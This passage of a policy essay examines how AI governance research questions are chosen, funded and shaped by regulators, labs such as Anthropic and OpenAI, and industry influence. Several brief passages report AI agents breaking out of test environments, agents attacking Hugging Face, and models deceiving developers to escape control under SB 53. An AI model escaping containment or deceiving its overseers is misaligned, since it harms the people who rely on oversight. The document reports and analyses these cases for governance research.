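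Doubts about feasibility can also keep a question off the list. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a gap between what people want from AI governance and what they expect to get. Participants in the study considered policies such as greater citizen participation desirable, but less probable and less feasible. An official who shares this view will not commission a study of how to involve citizens in AI policy, even though the lack of a workable design may be one reason it seems infeasible. So the fact that nobody has asked a question is weak evidence about its worth. A researcher can usually find out more in one conversation, and if practitioners tried an idea and the courts stopped them, that is a much better reason to drop the topic than their lack of time for it.

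Practitioners sometimes fund exploratory research. In a comment under Dafoe's Future of Humanity Institute essay, researchers described a project on "epistemic security", meaning a society's ability to protect how it produces and shares reliable information. They ran it with the Alan Turing Institute and the UK government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In a series of workshops, they invented plausible crises and studied how threats to reliable information would hamper the response. No minister had a decision pending on any of these crises, so the researchers were looking for new problems with a practitioner as a partner.

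The example weakens the claim that researchers need distance from practitioners to find problems. It probably doesn't apply widely, because a defence laboratory exists partly to look ahead, while an office that reviews incident reports has a different job. Partners may also be keener to explore outside threats than problems they cause themselves. A defence laboratory has an obvious reason to study what hostile states could do to public debate, but less reason to study its own government's effect on that debate.

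### Taking institutions as given

The Canadian theorist Robert Cox thought this kind of limit was built into practical research. In *Social forces, states, and world orders* (1981), he accepted that practical knowledge always starts from a fragment of reality, and he divided theory into two types. Problem-solving theory "takes the world as it finds it" (quoted in E-International Relations' *IR Theory*). Its theorists accept existing institutions and power relations as a framework and try to make them work smoothly by dealing with particular sources of trouble. Critical theorists ask where those institutions and relations came from and whether they are changing.

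Cox wrote that "theory is always for someone and for some purpose", which people often read as an attack on problem-solving. E-International Relations disputes this reading. Cox thought problem-solving theory got its strength from holding everything outside the problem constant, but he objected that its users wrongly considered it free of values. He saw it as conservative, because whatever the theorist holds constant escapes criticism. He also wanted to limit critical theory to alternatives that could feasibly grow out of the world as it is.

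Both types of research could take up SB 53. A problem-solver might work out on which day a lab "discovered" an incident. A critical theorist might ask how developers came to be the ones who decide whether a reportable event has occurred, and whether a law could feasibly give inspectors direct access to the logs instead. Labs are unlikely to commission the second study. Most research on how organisations manage AI is of the first type almost by definition. *Discerning Between the "easy" and "Hard" Problems of AI Governance* describes the "easy problem" as getting an organisation's AI systems to match external laws, values and norms. Someone working on that problem treats the law as the standard and so doesn't need to ask whether it is a good one.

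*Can critical policy studies outsmart AI?* (2022), by Regine Paul, a political scientist at the University of Bergen, proposes a critical research agenda with three lines of inquiry into the use of AI and automated decisions in government. Australia's Robodebt scheme, though much simpler than modern AI, can illustrate them. Officials automatically compared people's tax records with their welfare claims by averaging yearly income over fortnights, and demanded repayment from many people who owed nothing. The officials wanted to know how much money they could recover. Paul's first line concerns norms and values, so a researcher might ask how officials came to see overpaid claimants as the problem to solve. The second concerns how people and machines interact in practice, such as what staff did when a claimant disputed a calculation. The third concerns inequality and power, so a researcher might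 ask why a person with little money had to disprove a debt that the government had not properly established.

Paul's work on the European Union looks more closely at a regulator's own motives. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, banning some uses, setting strict conditions for high-risk ones and leaving low-risk ones largely alone. A European Commission official might ask a researcher which systems belong in the high-risk group. In *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, Paul (2024) instead analysed a large set of documents and expert interviews to learn why the Commission found the idea of risk so attractive. She concluded that sorting by risk helped the Commission create a common European AI market with a recognisable brand, since strict treatment of a few uses made the rest look trustworthy. In a related paper, *Three worlds of risk regulation*, she adds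 that the scheme allows the EU to pursue competing goals at once, promoting innovation for some systems and strictly policing others.

Evidence of this kind can show that officials connected risk with competitiveness in what they wrote and said. It is harder to show from documents and interviews that they would have drawn the categories differently if they had cared only about harm. Still, the finding gives anyone asked to improve the high-risk list a reason to check whether a system is missing from it for reasons of safety or trade. Carmel, Paul and Cobbe (2024), in *Public Policy and Artificial Intelligence*, suggest a similar check on how people define AI and where they decide regulation should stop. In California, a lab's lawyers will ask whether the company exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold, while a critical scholar would ask who argued for that number and which developers it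 leaves out.

The obvious worry about research that goes beyond practitioners' questions is that nobody will use the answers. An E-International Relations article reports international relations scholar Chris Brown's view that the critical theories of the 1980s did not fulfil their promise and that problem-solving theory has contributed much more. The article disputes this, but some of Robert Cox's allies share part of the worry. Timothy Sinclair, a former New Zealand Treasury official who co-edited Cox's collected essays, admits in *Robert W. Cox's Method of Historical Structures Redux* (2016) that scholars completed less research with Cox's method than the early enthusiasm had suggested. He also considers the transformation of the world too distant a goal to be very practical, and finds that the sharp split between critical and problem-solving theory puts off people who want to change things.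 *AI policymaking as drama* raises the related question of what critical scholars can contribute when it is unclear how seriously to take the official language of democracy and public engagement.

Sinclair would combine the two approaches by placing problem-solving studies of particular institutions inside a longer history of how those institutions arose. He calls this "policy-relevant critical theory," a term he borrows from Michael Schechter. A study of incident reporting done this way would propose a definition of "discover" and explain why the legislature left the word undefined. That explanation would help a lawyer guess how a court might read the word.

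When people say that critical work has no user, they usually mean that it has no user in government. But an advocacy group that wanted to move a product into the EU's high-risk category could use Paul's account of how the Commission thinks about markets. Critical scholars also question alternatives that they and their allies might favour. The International Public Policy Association asks whether attempts in Brazil and India to build different kinds of AI, which promise sustainability or social inclusion, will lead to something more progressive. An activist in either country might prefer not to ask that, for much the same reason that a regulator would not ask Paul's question.

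### Answers that arrive too late

Even when a practitioner asks the right question, research can take too long to answer it. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* contrasts rule-making that takes years with rapid changes in AI, and research has the same difficulty. *Ten Hard Problems* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) is a careful survey, about 43,000 words long, of obstacles to the safe and beneficial use of AI. It appeared in February 2024 but reviewed literature only up to January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, the model most of its readers were discussing by the time it came out.

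Politics can make a question obsolete even faster. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, according to the Jackson School of International Studies at the University of Washington, set up a framework for federal agencies to adopt risk-based practices for governing AI. Under the order, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made companies report every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finalized the rule. Labs then no longer needed any research done that autumn on how to complete the quarterly reports.

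But the threshold survived in SB 53, which California's governor signed eight months later. A researcher who had spent the autumn of 2024 studying whether computing power is a good way to identify the models that need oversight could have helped California.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of question matters. Suppose that questions of a certain type lapse at a steady rate, so that half of them are gone after a time h. If the research takes a time T, the chance that the question still matters when the answer arrives is

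2^(−T/h)

If a question has a half-life of 12 months, a study that takes 18 months has a 35% chance of arriving in time, and one that takes six months has a 71% chance. If the half-life is ten years, even the 18-month study has a 90% chance. These half-lives are invented, and nobody seems to have measured real ones, but under this model a researcher can improve the odds by working faster or choosing a question that lasts longer.

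Researchers work faster mostly by already knowing the subject, as Governor Newsom's two-month deadline showed. Dafoe makes the same argument about assets over a much longer timescale. Knowing the subject also means less is lost when practitioners stop asking a question. A researcher who had studied the Commerce Department's quarterly reports had no client by February 2025, but knew a good deal about reporting rules when California's legislators started writing one.

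Longer-lasting questions are harder to choose, because a general question can stay open for ten years without anyone needing the answer. Practitioners can help, since they know which of their problems come back. For example, California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to SB 53's key definitions every year, so a researcher who misses one year's deadline with a better definition of a frontier model can submit it the next year.

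## What do regulators, labs and auditors ask for, and does research supply it?

Practitioners know which of their problems recur, but researchers can use that knowledge only if someone shares it. In Britain, government departments publish lists of questions they would like researchers to answer. Labs have started to publish similar lists, often with funding. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its own questions and pays outsiders to study some of them.

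### How a question leaves a government department

The British lists are called Areas of Research Interest, or ARIs. They began with a 2015 review of the UK's research councils, in which the geneticist Paul Nurse recommended that the government state its research needs more systematically. All the main departments have now published one, according to *Government and academia*, a 2026 assessment by the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

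A question usually starts when officials lack evidence on something. The department's chief scientific adviser collects these questions with the heads of policy and analysis, and may consult outside academics. The Government Office for Science offers officials guidance in *Writing and using Areas of Research Interest* and sponsors a searchable database of live questions. A researcher who finds a relevant question can send the department a summary of existing work, usually through a shared email inbox, or cite the question in a grant application. Departments rarely attach funding to their questions, so new research usually needs another funder.

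The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy in the UK, sorted its first list of AI questions into six groups (DSIT, 2024): the labour market, productivity and growth, other effects on society, the UK's own capabilities, the use of AI in public services, and how to assess and prepare for risks. DSIT said the list was not meant to constrain research. Some of the questions are good starting points for a study, such as how to tell whether AI caused a particular harm, or whether AI companies have enough incentive to measure and prevent risks. "How can we ensure use of AI is ethical?" is a harder question to start from. DSIT also asks how to ensure that public attitudes to AI are positive, which assumes that they should be. Other departments are interested in AI too. For example, DCMS, the culture department, wants research on how AI changes creative work and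 on the resulting questions of trust and responsibility.

Nobody has systematically evaluated whether the lists achieve what departments want from them. *A review of 'Areas of Research Interest' (ARIs)* (Smithson, Mycock and Buckley, 2026) collects the evidence that exists. By one estimate, only a few hundred of the UK's 50,000 or more active academic researchers have engaged with the national lists, though many of the rest work on subjects of little interest to any department. Research-intensive universities have dominated the responses, since they have staff to watch for new questions and internal funds to spend on answering them. Some departments did not check their inboxes regularly. Two committees of the Welsh parliament had more success with the method, receiving nearly 90 submissions from 27 universities, mostly from people who had never dealt with the parliament before.

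Much of the research that departments want may already exist. The Institute for Government cites a 2024 study that matched 81% of ARIs to at least one existing grant from UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. Smithson and colleagues report a similar suggestion that up to 80% of the topics have a substantial body of evidence that departments have hardly used. If so, officials mostly need summaries of it, which universities reward less than new findings. But the study's matches are only by topic, so a grant on AI and employment would match DSIT's question about which occupations are most at risk, whether or not the research answered it.

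The published lists also differ from what officials need day to day. Some policy staff told the Institute for Government that ARIs seemed abstract compared with the issues they were dealing with, and departments may withhold questions that touch on national security or sensitive politics. Lists can also become outdated. Guidance suggests renewing them about every three years, but the Home Office had not updated its own since June 2019. Researchers may therefore take up listed questions that officials no longer need answered.

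### Questions with grants attached

AISI's technical staff can do some of the research themselves. Its *Our Research Agenda* dates from 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). It covers six risks: cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, other crime, AI systems that act without proper human control, harm to society as AI spreads, and manipulation of people. AISI chose risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce.

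AISI's questions are much narrower than DSIT's. For example, it wants to know how much AI helps unskilled people carry out cyberattacks, and plans to test this by giving some of them an AI model and others only the internet. It also wants "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which an AI agent has to complete a whole attack instead of one step. A researcher could design either study from AISI's description. But AISI says it can't publish the full scope of its work because it is sensitive. It gives no details of its work on dangerous science, so a biologist who wanted to help would have to ask for them.

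Outsiders have some influence on AISI's research questions. AISI's *Academic Engagement* describes workshops that end in a "problem book", a list of questions that the participants agree are important. The first came from workshops at DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker conference, and covers weaknesses in AI software and the malicious use of AI models. AISI then used these problems to help choose its priorities for joint projects with academics. Researchers apply with a CV and a 500-word proposal, then refine the idea with AISI staff until both sides want to pursue it. Projects usually last four to six months, and AISI shares the results publicly.

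AISI also funds outside research. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced £5 million in March 2025 for researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world. The fund covers the safety of critical systems, the prevention of misuse and human oversight of AI, among other problems. Each grant is between £50,000 and £200,000, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects. Applicants have to show a clear path to impact and propose research that would not happen without the grant.

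A second AISI programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on ways to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or to build systems that do not attempt them. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the project's questions by academic discipline so that specialists can find those in their field. It also suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the research group Redwood Research. A researcher may therefore receive public money to work on a lab's question, and the paperwork would name only the government.

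### What labs want outsiders to study

In May, Anthropic (2026) published the research questions of its in-house research group, the Anthropic Institute. It wrote them with staff and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body charged with keeping the company's actions in humanity's long-term interest. The questions cover the spread of AI through the economy, new threats, the effects of AI on people and institutions, and the use of AI to do AI research. They include how junior lawyers and programmers will become experts if AI takes over the tasks they learn from, and how to run a "fire drill" to test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments in an intelligence explosion, meaning rapidly accelerating AI progress as AI systems improve their successors.

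Outside researchers can work on these questions through a four-month paid fellowship with mentors from the institute. Anthropic has a separate fellowship for technical safety research, which more than 200 people have joined since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. That publication rate shows the fellows are productive, but it is weaker evidence that anyone outside the company needed the answers.

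Anthropic's largest offer is the $200 million it committed in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) to outside research on preparing for AI's effects on work and income. Most projects will receive between $5 million and $30 million. The minimum is $1 million, roughly four times AISI's largest Challenge Fund grant, and individuals cannot apply in a personal capacity. The company says it found many small grants hard to manage, so its preference for large ones is partly administrative, but that preference will favour institutions that already know how to run large trials.

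Many of the interventions come from a policy framework that Anthropic published a month earlier, including tax credits for employers who keep their workers, and investment accounts that would give people a stake in the growth from AI. Anthropic is therefore an advocate seeking evidence on its own proposals. The research could help it argue for them, but a large randomised trial could also show that one does not work. Anthropic asks grantees to publish what they learn at key milestones instead of waiting until the end.

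OpenAI and Google DeepMind have smaller programmes. OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027, with priorities such as safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents and serious misuse. Fellows receive a stipend, a mentor, computing support and credit to use OpenAI's models, and should produce an output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They do not get access to internal systems, so they can study how a released model behaves, but probably not how OpenAI decided that it was safe to release.

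*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million from Google DeepMind and its partners for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents from different organisations interact. The funders want realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, secure systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents after release. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists grants of up to $300,000 and grants of $300,000 to $1 million. The partners include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and ARIA, a British public research agency, so it would be hard to say which funder's question a successful applicant was answering.

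These lists leave out many problems that lab staff face. For example, neither Anthropic's list nor the priorities named by OpenAI and Google DeepMind include the question of when a company has "discovered" an incident under SB 53. Labs also ask GovAI's researchers privately for help with their safety policies. The published lists are therefore a better guide to what labs want researchers to study than to what their staff urgently need.

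### What auditors need

An auditor has to see the system, measure it and judge whether the result is good enough. Researchers have been most explicit about seeing the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's inner workings, including its weights, and look for hidden abilities or try to bring them out with further training. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and used the model, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results.

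"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. Most of its authors were academics, and researchers who want to study models have their own interest in wider access. But the argument holds up well for incident reporting, because an auditor looking for unreported incidents can't learn what is in the lab's logs by querying the model.

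AISI, itself an evaluator, describes its need for measurement in more detail than its other needs. Its agenda includes a programme on the science of evaluations, which aims to make tests of AI accurate, robust and useful for decisions. By May 2025, AISI had built more than 80 automated tests of cyber skills. These tests are quick enough to run before a model's release, but AISI found that they often underestimate the most a model can do, because a skilled attacker would use it more cleverly. AISI therefore also has security experts work with the model directly, which gives a better estimate but takes up the time of experts who are in short supply.

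AISI reported similar limits in its tests of whether models help with crime. The tests used only text, allowed only one exchange, and measured whether a model complied, not how much its answer would help a criminal. A model could fail such a test and be of little use to a real fraudster, or pass it and give useful help over a longer conversation. AISI planned to compare people using AI with people using internet search, and to have experts write the marking scheme.

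Even with a perfect measurement, an auditor needs a standard to judge whether a model is acceptable. AISI tries to turn its findings into best practices and protocols and to get developers to adopt them. SB 53 leaves large developers to set the thresholds in their own frameworks, so an auditor in California can check whether a lab kept its commitments but has no common rule for judging whether those commitments are adequate. The state's new standards for auditors' independence matter when evaluators need a lab's permission to access its models, but they do not specify how much evidence an audit requires.

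### Where the lists meet

Governments, labs and auditors all want better ways to measure what AI systems can do, as well as early signs of economic change. In 2024 DSIT wanted to know which rapid indicators would show AI's effect on the labour market. In 2026 Anthropic promised to publish more detailed and frequent data on how people use its models, and said it would try to be an early warning signal. Anthropic held the information DSIT wanted, and academics could help mainly by checking what can be inferred about everyone else from one company's customers.

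The groups differ more in what they ask about the labs themselves. DSIT wanted to know whether AI companies have sufficient incentives to prevent harm. Anthropic's list has nothing as direct about its current incentives, though Anthropic does ask whether governments or companies should be able to slow an intelligence explosion. It also asks what rules and tools would let people outside the labs study how the public uses AI. An auditor would want much the same access, but before the lab had decided what to share.

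### Policies that assume tools nobody has

For *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) read policy documents from the US, the EU and China, worked out which technical tools each policy would require, and compared these with the state of the art. They found significant gaps. For example, a government might require developers to test for dangerous abilities when nobody could say how reliable the tests were. They wanted more technical researchers to work on the missing tools, and more of them inside government.

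Both sides of that comparison have since changed. The main US federal order is no longer in force, but California, New York and the EU now have rules that officials will have to enforce. On the technical side, AISI has cyber tests and a set of 50 tasks for judging whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without human help.

The gap has probably become more urgent even where it has narrowed. In 2024 a missing method was mostly a problem for future rules, but now it can be a problem for an official with a case to decide. Evaluators want realistic test environments, and since AI agents broke out of several in 2026, they now also need to show that an agent cannot get from a simulated network into a real one.

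### State reports and the risk literature

Legislators may also overlook problems that researchers write about often. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, looked for such omissions in the reports of committees that US states had set up to study AI. They found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. They compared every risk mentioned in the reports with the AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 700 risks from 65 documents into 24 categories.

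| Risk | Share of 18 state reports | Share of 65 research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity (all kinds) | 61% | 70% |
| Misinformation (all kinds) | 44% | 46% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 50% | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

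(The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons in the state reports, but its table gives 16%. The table must be right, since two reports of 18 would be 11% and three would be 17%.)

The two sources agree closely on familiar harms and differ most on catastrophic ones. Migineishvili and colleagues tested the overall difference with a chi-squared test and got a statistic of 40.04 and a p-value of 0.015. If both sources divided their attention in the same way, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time.

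That p-value is unreliable because the test assumes that observations are independent and that each falls into only one category. The researchers counted a report once for every category of risk it mentioned, and could put a single sentence about biased training data in two categories. Recalculating the test from the published percentages gives a statistic of about 40 only if one treats some 660 mentions, which come from 83 documents, as separate observations. In addition, more than half of the expected counts for the state reports are below five, the usual minimum for this test.

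In the recalculation, almost 12 of the 40 points of difference come from unequal performance across groups, which state reports mention more often than the literature does. About six come from AI pursuing its own goals. Migineishvili and colleagues marked five of the 24 risks as significantly over- or under-represented, but they used a cutoff so loose that it would flag four or five by chance. At the more usual cutoff, only unequal performance and AI pursuing its own goals remain significant.

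The finding about AI's own goals does not depend on the test. State committees ignored a risk that appears in nearly half of the research documents. If each state report had a 48% chance of mentioning the risk, the chance that all 18 would leave it out would be less than one in 100,000.

The committee reports did not necessarily need to mention the risk as often as the repository's documents, which were included because they classify AI risks and so contain long lists of them. The committee reports ran from 5 to 100 pages and had other purposes, such as economic growth in 11 cases and better government services in 10. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry. They also present the repository as a guide to research on human–computer interaction, though they accept that it draws on several other fields. The 48% share therefore measures how common the risk is in lists of risks,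 which may be a poor guide to how much attention a legislator should give it.

The reports are also a poor guide to what states will do. The study's search stopped at the first suitable committee in each state, which in California led to a 2023 report on generative AI. Like the other 17 reports, it did not mention AI pursuing its own goals. Two years later California passed SB 53, which requires developers to report models that deceive them to escape control. A researcher who had chosen a topic from the 2023 report would have missed this provision, one of the more novel in the law.

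Some of the committees clearly needed definitions. Oregon's task force existed partly to find terms and definitions for use in legislation, and Colorado's wanted to define more precisely which decisions count as "consequential" under its law. Relevant research already existed, including Matthijs Maas's 2023 review of how people define the key terms in AI governance. Yet several committee reports offered no definition of AI, and many recommended more study or another committee. As with the British lists, part of the problem was that existing research had not reached the people who wanted it.

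Who speaks to a committee may also affect which risks it hears about. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and 11 from academia, and only three represented civic groups. Without records of the meetings, we can't tell whether a different mix would have changed the report.

### Why citations say little about use

Counting citations is one possible way to measure how much practitioners use research. The largest source for this is Overton, a database of policy documents. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, matched Overton with 18.3 million scholarly publications from 2010 to 2019 and found that policy documents had cited only 3.9% of them. The rate was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities and 0.9% in mathematics and computer science. AI governance research draws on both groups of fields, so neither rate is an obvious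 comparison for it.

Policy citations take time to accumulate. When Fang and colleagues collected their data in June 2020, policy documents had cited 6.5% of the publications from 2010 but only 0.8% of those from 2019, which had been out for 18 months at most. By this measure, almost any recent work on AI would look useless, even if officials were already reading it.

Fang and colleagues could count only publications with a DOI, a permanent identifier that journals give to articles. Much AI governance research appears as reports, blog posts and memos without one. Such a count would probably miss Green-Lowe's posts and CeSIA's essay on how to influence policy, even if a legislator had changed a vote after reading them.

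Overton also counts a broad range of texts as policy documents. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million of them and found scholarly references in only 7.7%. Governments produced about 86% of the documents and think tanks 6%. If one think tank cites another's journal article, the citation counts as policy use even if no official has read either document. The share of documents with references also varies by country, language and subject, so researchers in some places will seem more influential partly because Overton finds their citations more easily.

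A genuine citation by a government does not show how the government used the research. Instrumental and tactical uses each count as one citation, and conceptual use may leave none. Even SB 53's praise for the California Report's working group is ambiguous in this way.

A department could learn more by recording which submissions its officials read and what they did with them. Smithson and colleagues found no public evidence that any UK policy institution does this systematically for the research it receives through ARIs.

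## How can companies steer research without dictating its results?

Anthropic published its research questions in May 2026, so anyone could compare them with what regulators and auditors want and notice what was missing. Much of the influence that worries critics is harder to see. A company can steer research without asking anyone to change a result, by keeping an unwelcome finding to itself, choosing a test that is unlikely to reveal a problem, or paying for more work by researchers whose methods already suit it.

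### Influence and capture

The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971, in the classic account of regulatory capture, that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Stigler and also cites Ernesto Dal Bó's much broader definition, which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Read literally, Dal Bó's definition would count it as capture if a lab pointed out a drafting error in SB 53 and the legislature corrected it.

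*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more narrowly, as industry influence on policymakers that results in policy against the public interest. This excludes bad laws that no company sought, lobbying that fails, and lobbying that produces a good law.

Research is harder to judge this way, because nobody knows what a field would have found without the company. It is easier to ask two things about a particular project:

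- **The question test.** Would researchers have asked this question if the company had not been involved?
- **The publication test.** Would the public have seen the answer if the company had disliked it?

Failing the question test is often harmless. Irving Langmuir would probably never have studied the surfaces of General Electric's components if he had worked elsewhere, and his work there advanced physics. Failure matters more when many projects fail in the same direction, because the company is then choosing what the field knows. Failing the publication test does more damage to a single study, since a reader of a favourable result cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have appeared.

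Anthropic's $200 million fund will pay for some trials that probably fail the question test, because the company proposed the policies they examine. These trials should still pass the publication test if grantees publish at each milestone, as Anthropic asks. This suggests that the company has influenced the research without controlling it.

A company can also allow publication but change how the findings are presented. After AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the incident and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, which relays a Reuters story. The researchers said the main conclusions remained. The report's emphasis, however, reflected OpenAI's view of which parts deserved attention.

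### How a company can shape the evidence

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies affect what scientists learn about their products. Most of its cases come from social media, which researchers have studied for longer than today's AI models. The paper argues that technology differs from tobacco or oil because tech products collect the data that would reveal harm, so a company can learn about a problem through its normal business while outsiders have no data to examine.

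The simplest method is to hide internal findings. Four Meta staff members gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on the risks its virtual reality products posed to children. They said Meta had deleted evidence and its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using the headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the lawyers did give that advice, it was more effective than deletion, because a company has no findings to hide if it never collects the data.

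In a well-known case from AI, Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after refusing to retract a paper on problems with large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired her, while Google said that she had resigned. The paper still came out, but other employees learned that they could lose their jobs over such a paper.

A company can bias the published record by choosing which studies to publish, without deleting anything. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. Facebook had acted in response to a rise in hate speech during the protests of 2020. Hate speech then peaked and declined on all platforms, so almost anything the company tried then could have looked successful. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no paper by Facebook about a measure that had failed. They suspect that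 some did fail, but outsiders can't check.

Unpublished studies can make a published one much weaker evidence. Suppose a study reports harm 80% of the time if a product is harmful and 20% of the time if it is harmless. If a company runs one study and would publish any result, a finding of no harm divides the odds that the product is harmful by four. If the company instead runs five independent studies and publishes only one that found no harm, it will have such a study to publish 67% of the time if the product is harmful (1 − 0.8⁵) and almost always if it is harmless. The published study then divides the odds by only about 1.5, although readers see the same paper.

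Researchers can also favour an outcome through the design of a study. When Meta looked for benefits to users' well-being, it counted results as significant at a lenient cutoff of 0.1. A study of the 2020 US election, run by Meta with academics, found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. The researchers then corrected for the number of comparisons they had made, which raised the p-value to 0.076, and treated the effect as not significant, though it would have met the cutoff Meta had used for benefits. The correction was good practice, and the fault lies in applying different standards to favourable and unfavourable results.

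Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content while the election research was under way, and the first papers did not disclose them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution. An AI lab could similarly influence results through its choice of tests. AISI found that automated tests often underestimate what a model can do, so a lab that wanted a reassuring result could run only those tests and report them honestly.

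Some companies pay for research that draws attention to other causes of a problem. Coca-Cola funded extensive work on the link between obesity and a sedentary life. The strategy works because the link is real, and it makes sugar look less important. The equivalent in technology is research on users. Facebook argued in a study it produced that users were more responsible than its algorithm for polarisation, and several platforms supported studies of labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. The evidence is weaker in AI. One researcher whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that companies' focus on generated text and images left police and military uses of AI neglected, but did not cite a study as an example.

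A company can limit what a study is able to find by limiting the data it shares. In a project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, Meta agreed to give four selected laboratories data on teenage users. The laboratories could not ask what content the teenagers had seen. Meta's internal research had already found that content close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% of what other teenagers saw. An outside team without data on content could not have found this difference.

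AI companies have begun to give outside researchers limited access. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes a 2026 pilot in which staff from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside OpenAI to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic offered METR access similar to an employee's but excluded its models' architecture, which it considered too likely to leak.

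Researchers who rely on a company for data may also become cautious without being told to. X, formerly Twitter, sent some academics notices to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. Anyone whose career was built on such data would have had reason to be cautious about what they published next.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

The publication test is hardest to apply inside a company, because outsiders rarely know what its staff have found. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish economic research on the downsides of AI, such as lost jobs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), at least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal farewell message that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's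 "de facto advocacy arm".

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied both benefits and disruption. In an internal message, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it had to take responsibility for outcomes because it was "an actor in the world" as well as a research institution.

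The denial doesn't rule out suppression, since a team can grow and still hold back particular findings. But the accusation is also unproven. Wired relied on anonymous sources and internal messages, and eWeek and Gizmodo repeated its story without adding independent evidence. None of them identified a finished study that OpenAI refused to release. The known facts are consistent with either suppression or an ordinary disagreement about how cautious a company's economists should be.

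Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research until October 2024, wrote when he left that so many people reviewed the company's output that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose career has been in political damage control. When the head of research reports to someone who handles public relations, the economists on the team can tell which findings will cause trouble without an explicit ban.

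This kind of pressure can reach people who are free to publish. According to Fortune (2024), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. The paper was already out, so it passed the publication test, but anyone who heard about the quarrel would have had reason to expect the same treatment for writing another.

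OpenAI also works with outside economists, such as Professor Annie Liang of Northwestern University, who join the team part-time to lead their own work. This should help with the question test, because academics bring their own interests. We would need to see the terms of their agreements on unwelcome results to know whether their projects pass the publication test.

### Changing a field without changing anyone's mind

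Companies can also bias a field through studies that pass both tests. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a company can do this by finding researchers whose methods already tend to give results it likes and paying them to do more of the same.

Their example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so many doctors expected the drugs to prevent them. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's team at Harvard judged drugs by whether patients died, which took years and was expensive. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks.

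Drug companies mostly funded the quicker method. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate the drugs, and researchers without company money gradually adopted the same method. When Winkle noticed signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

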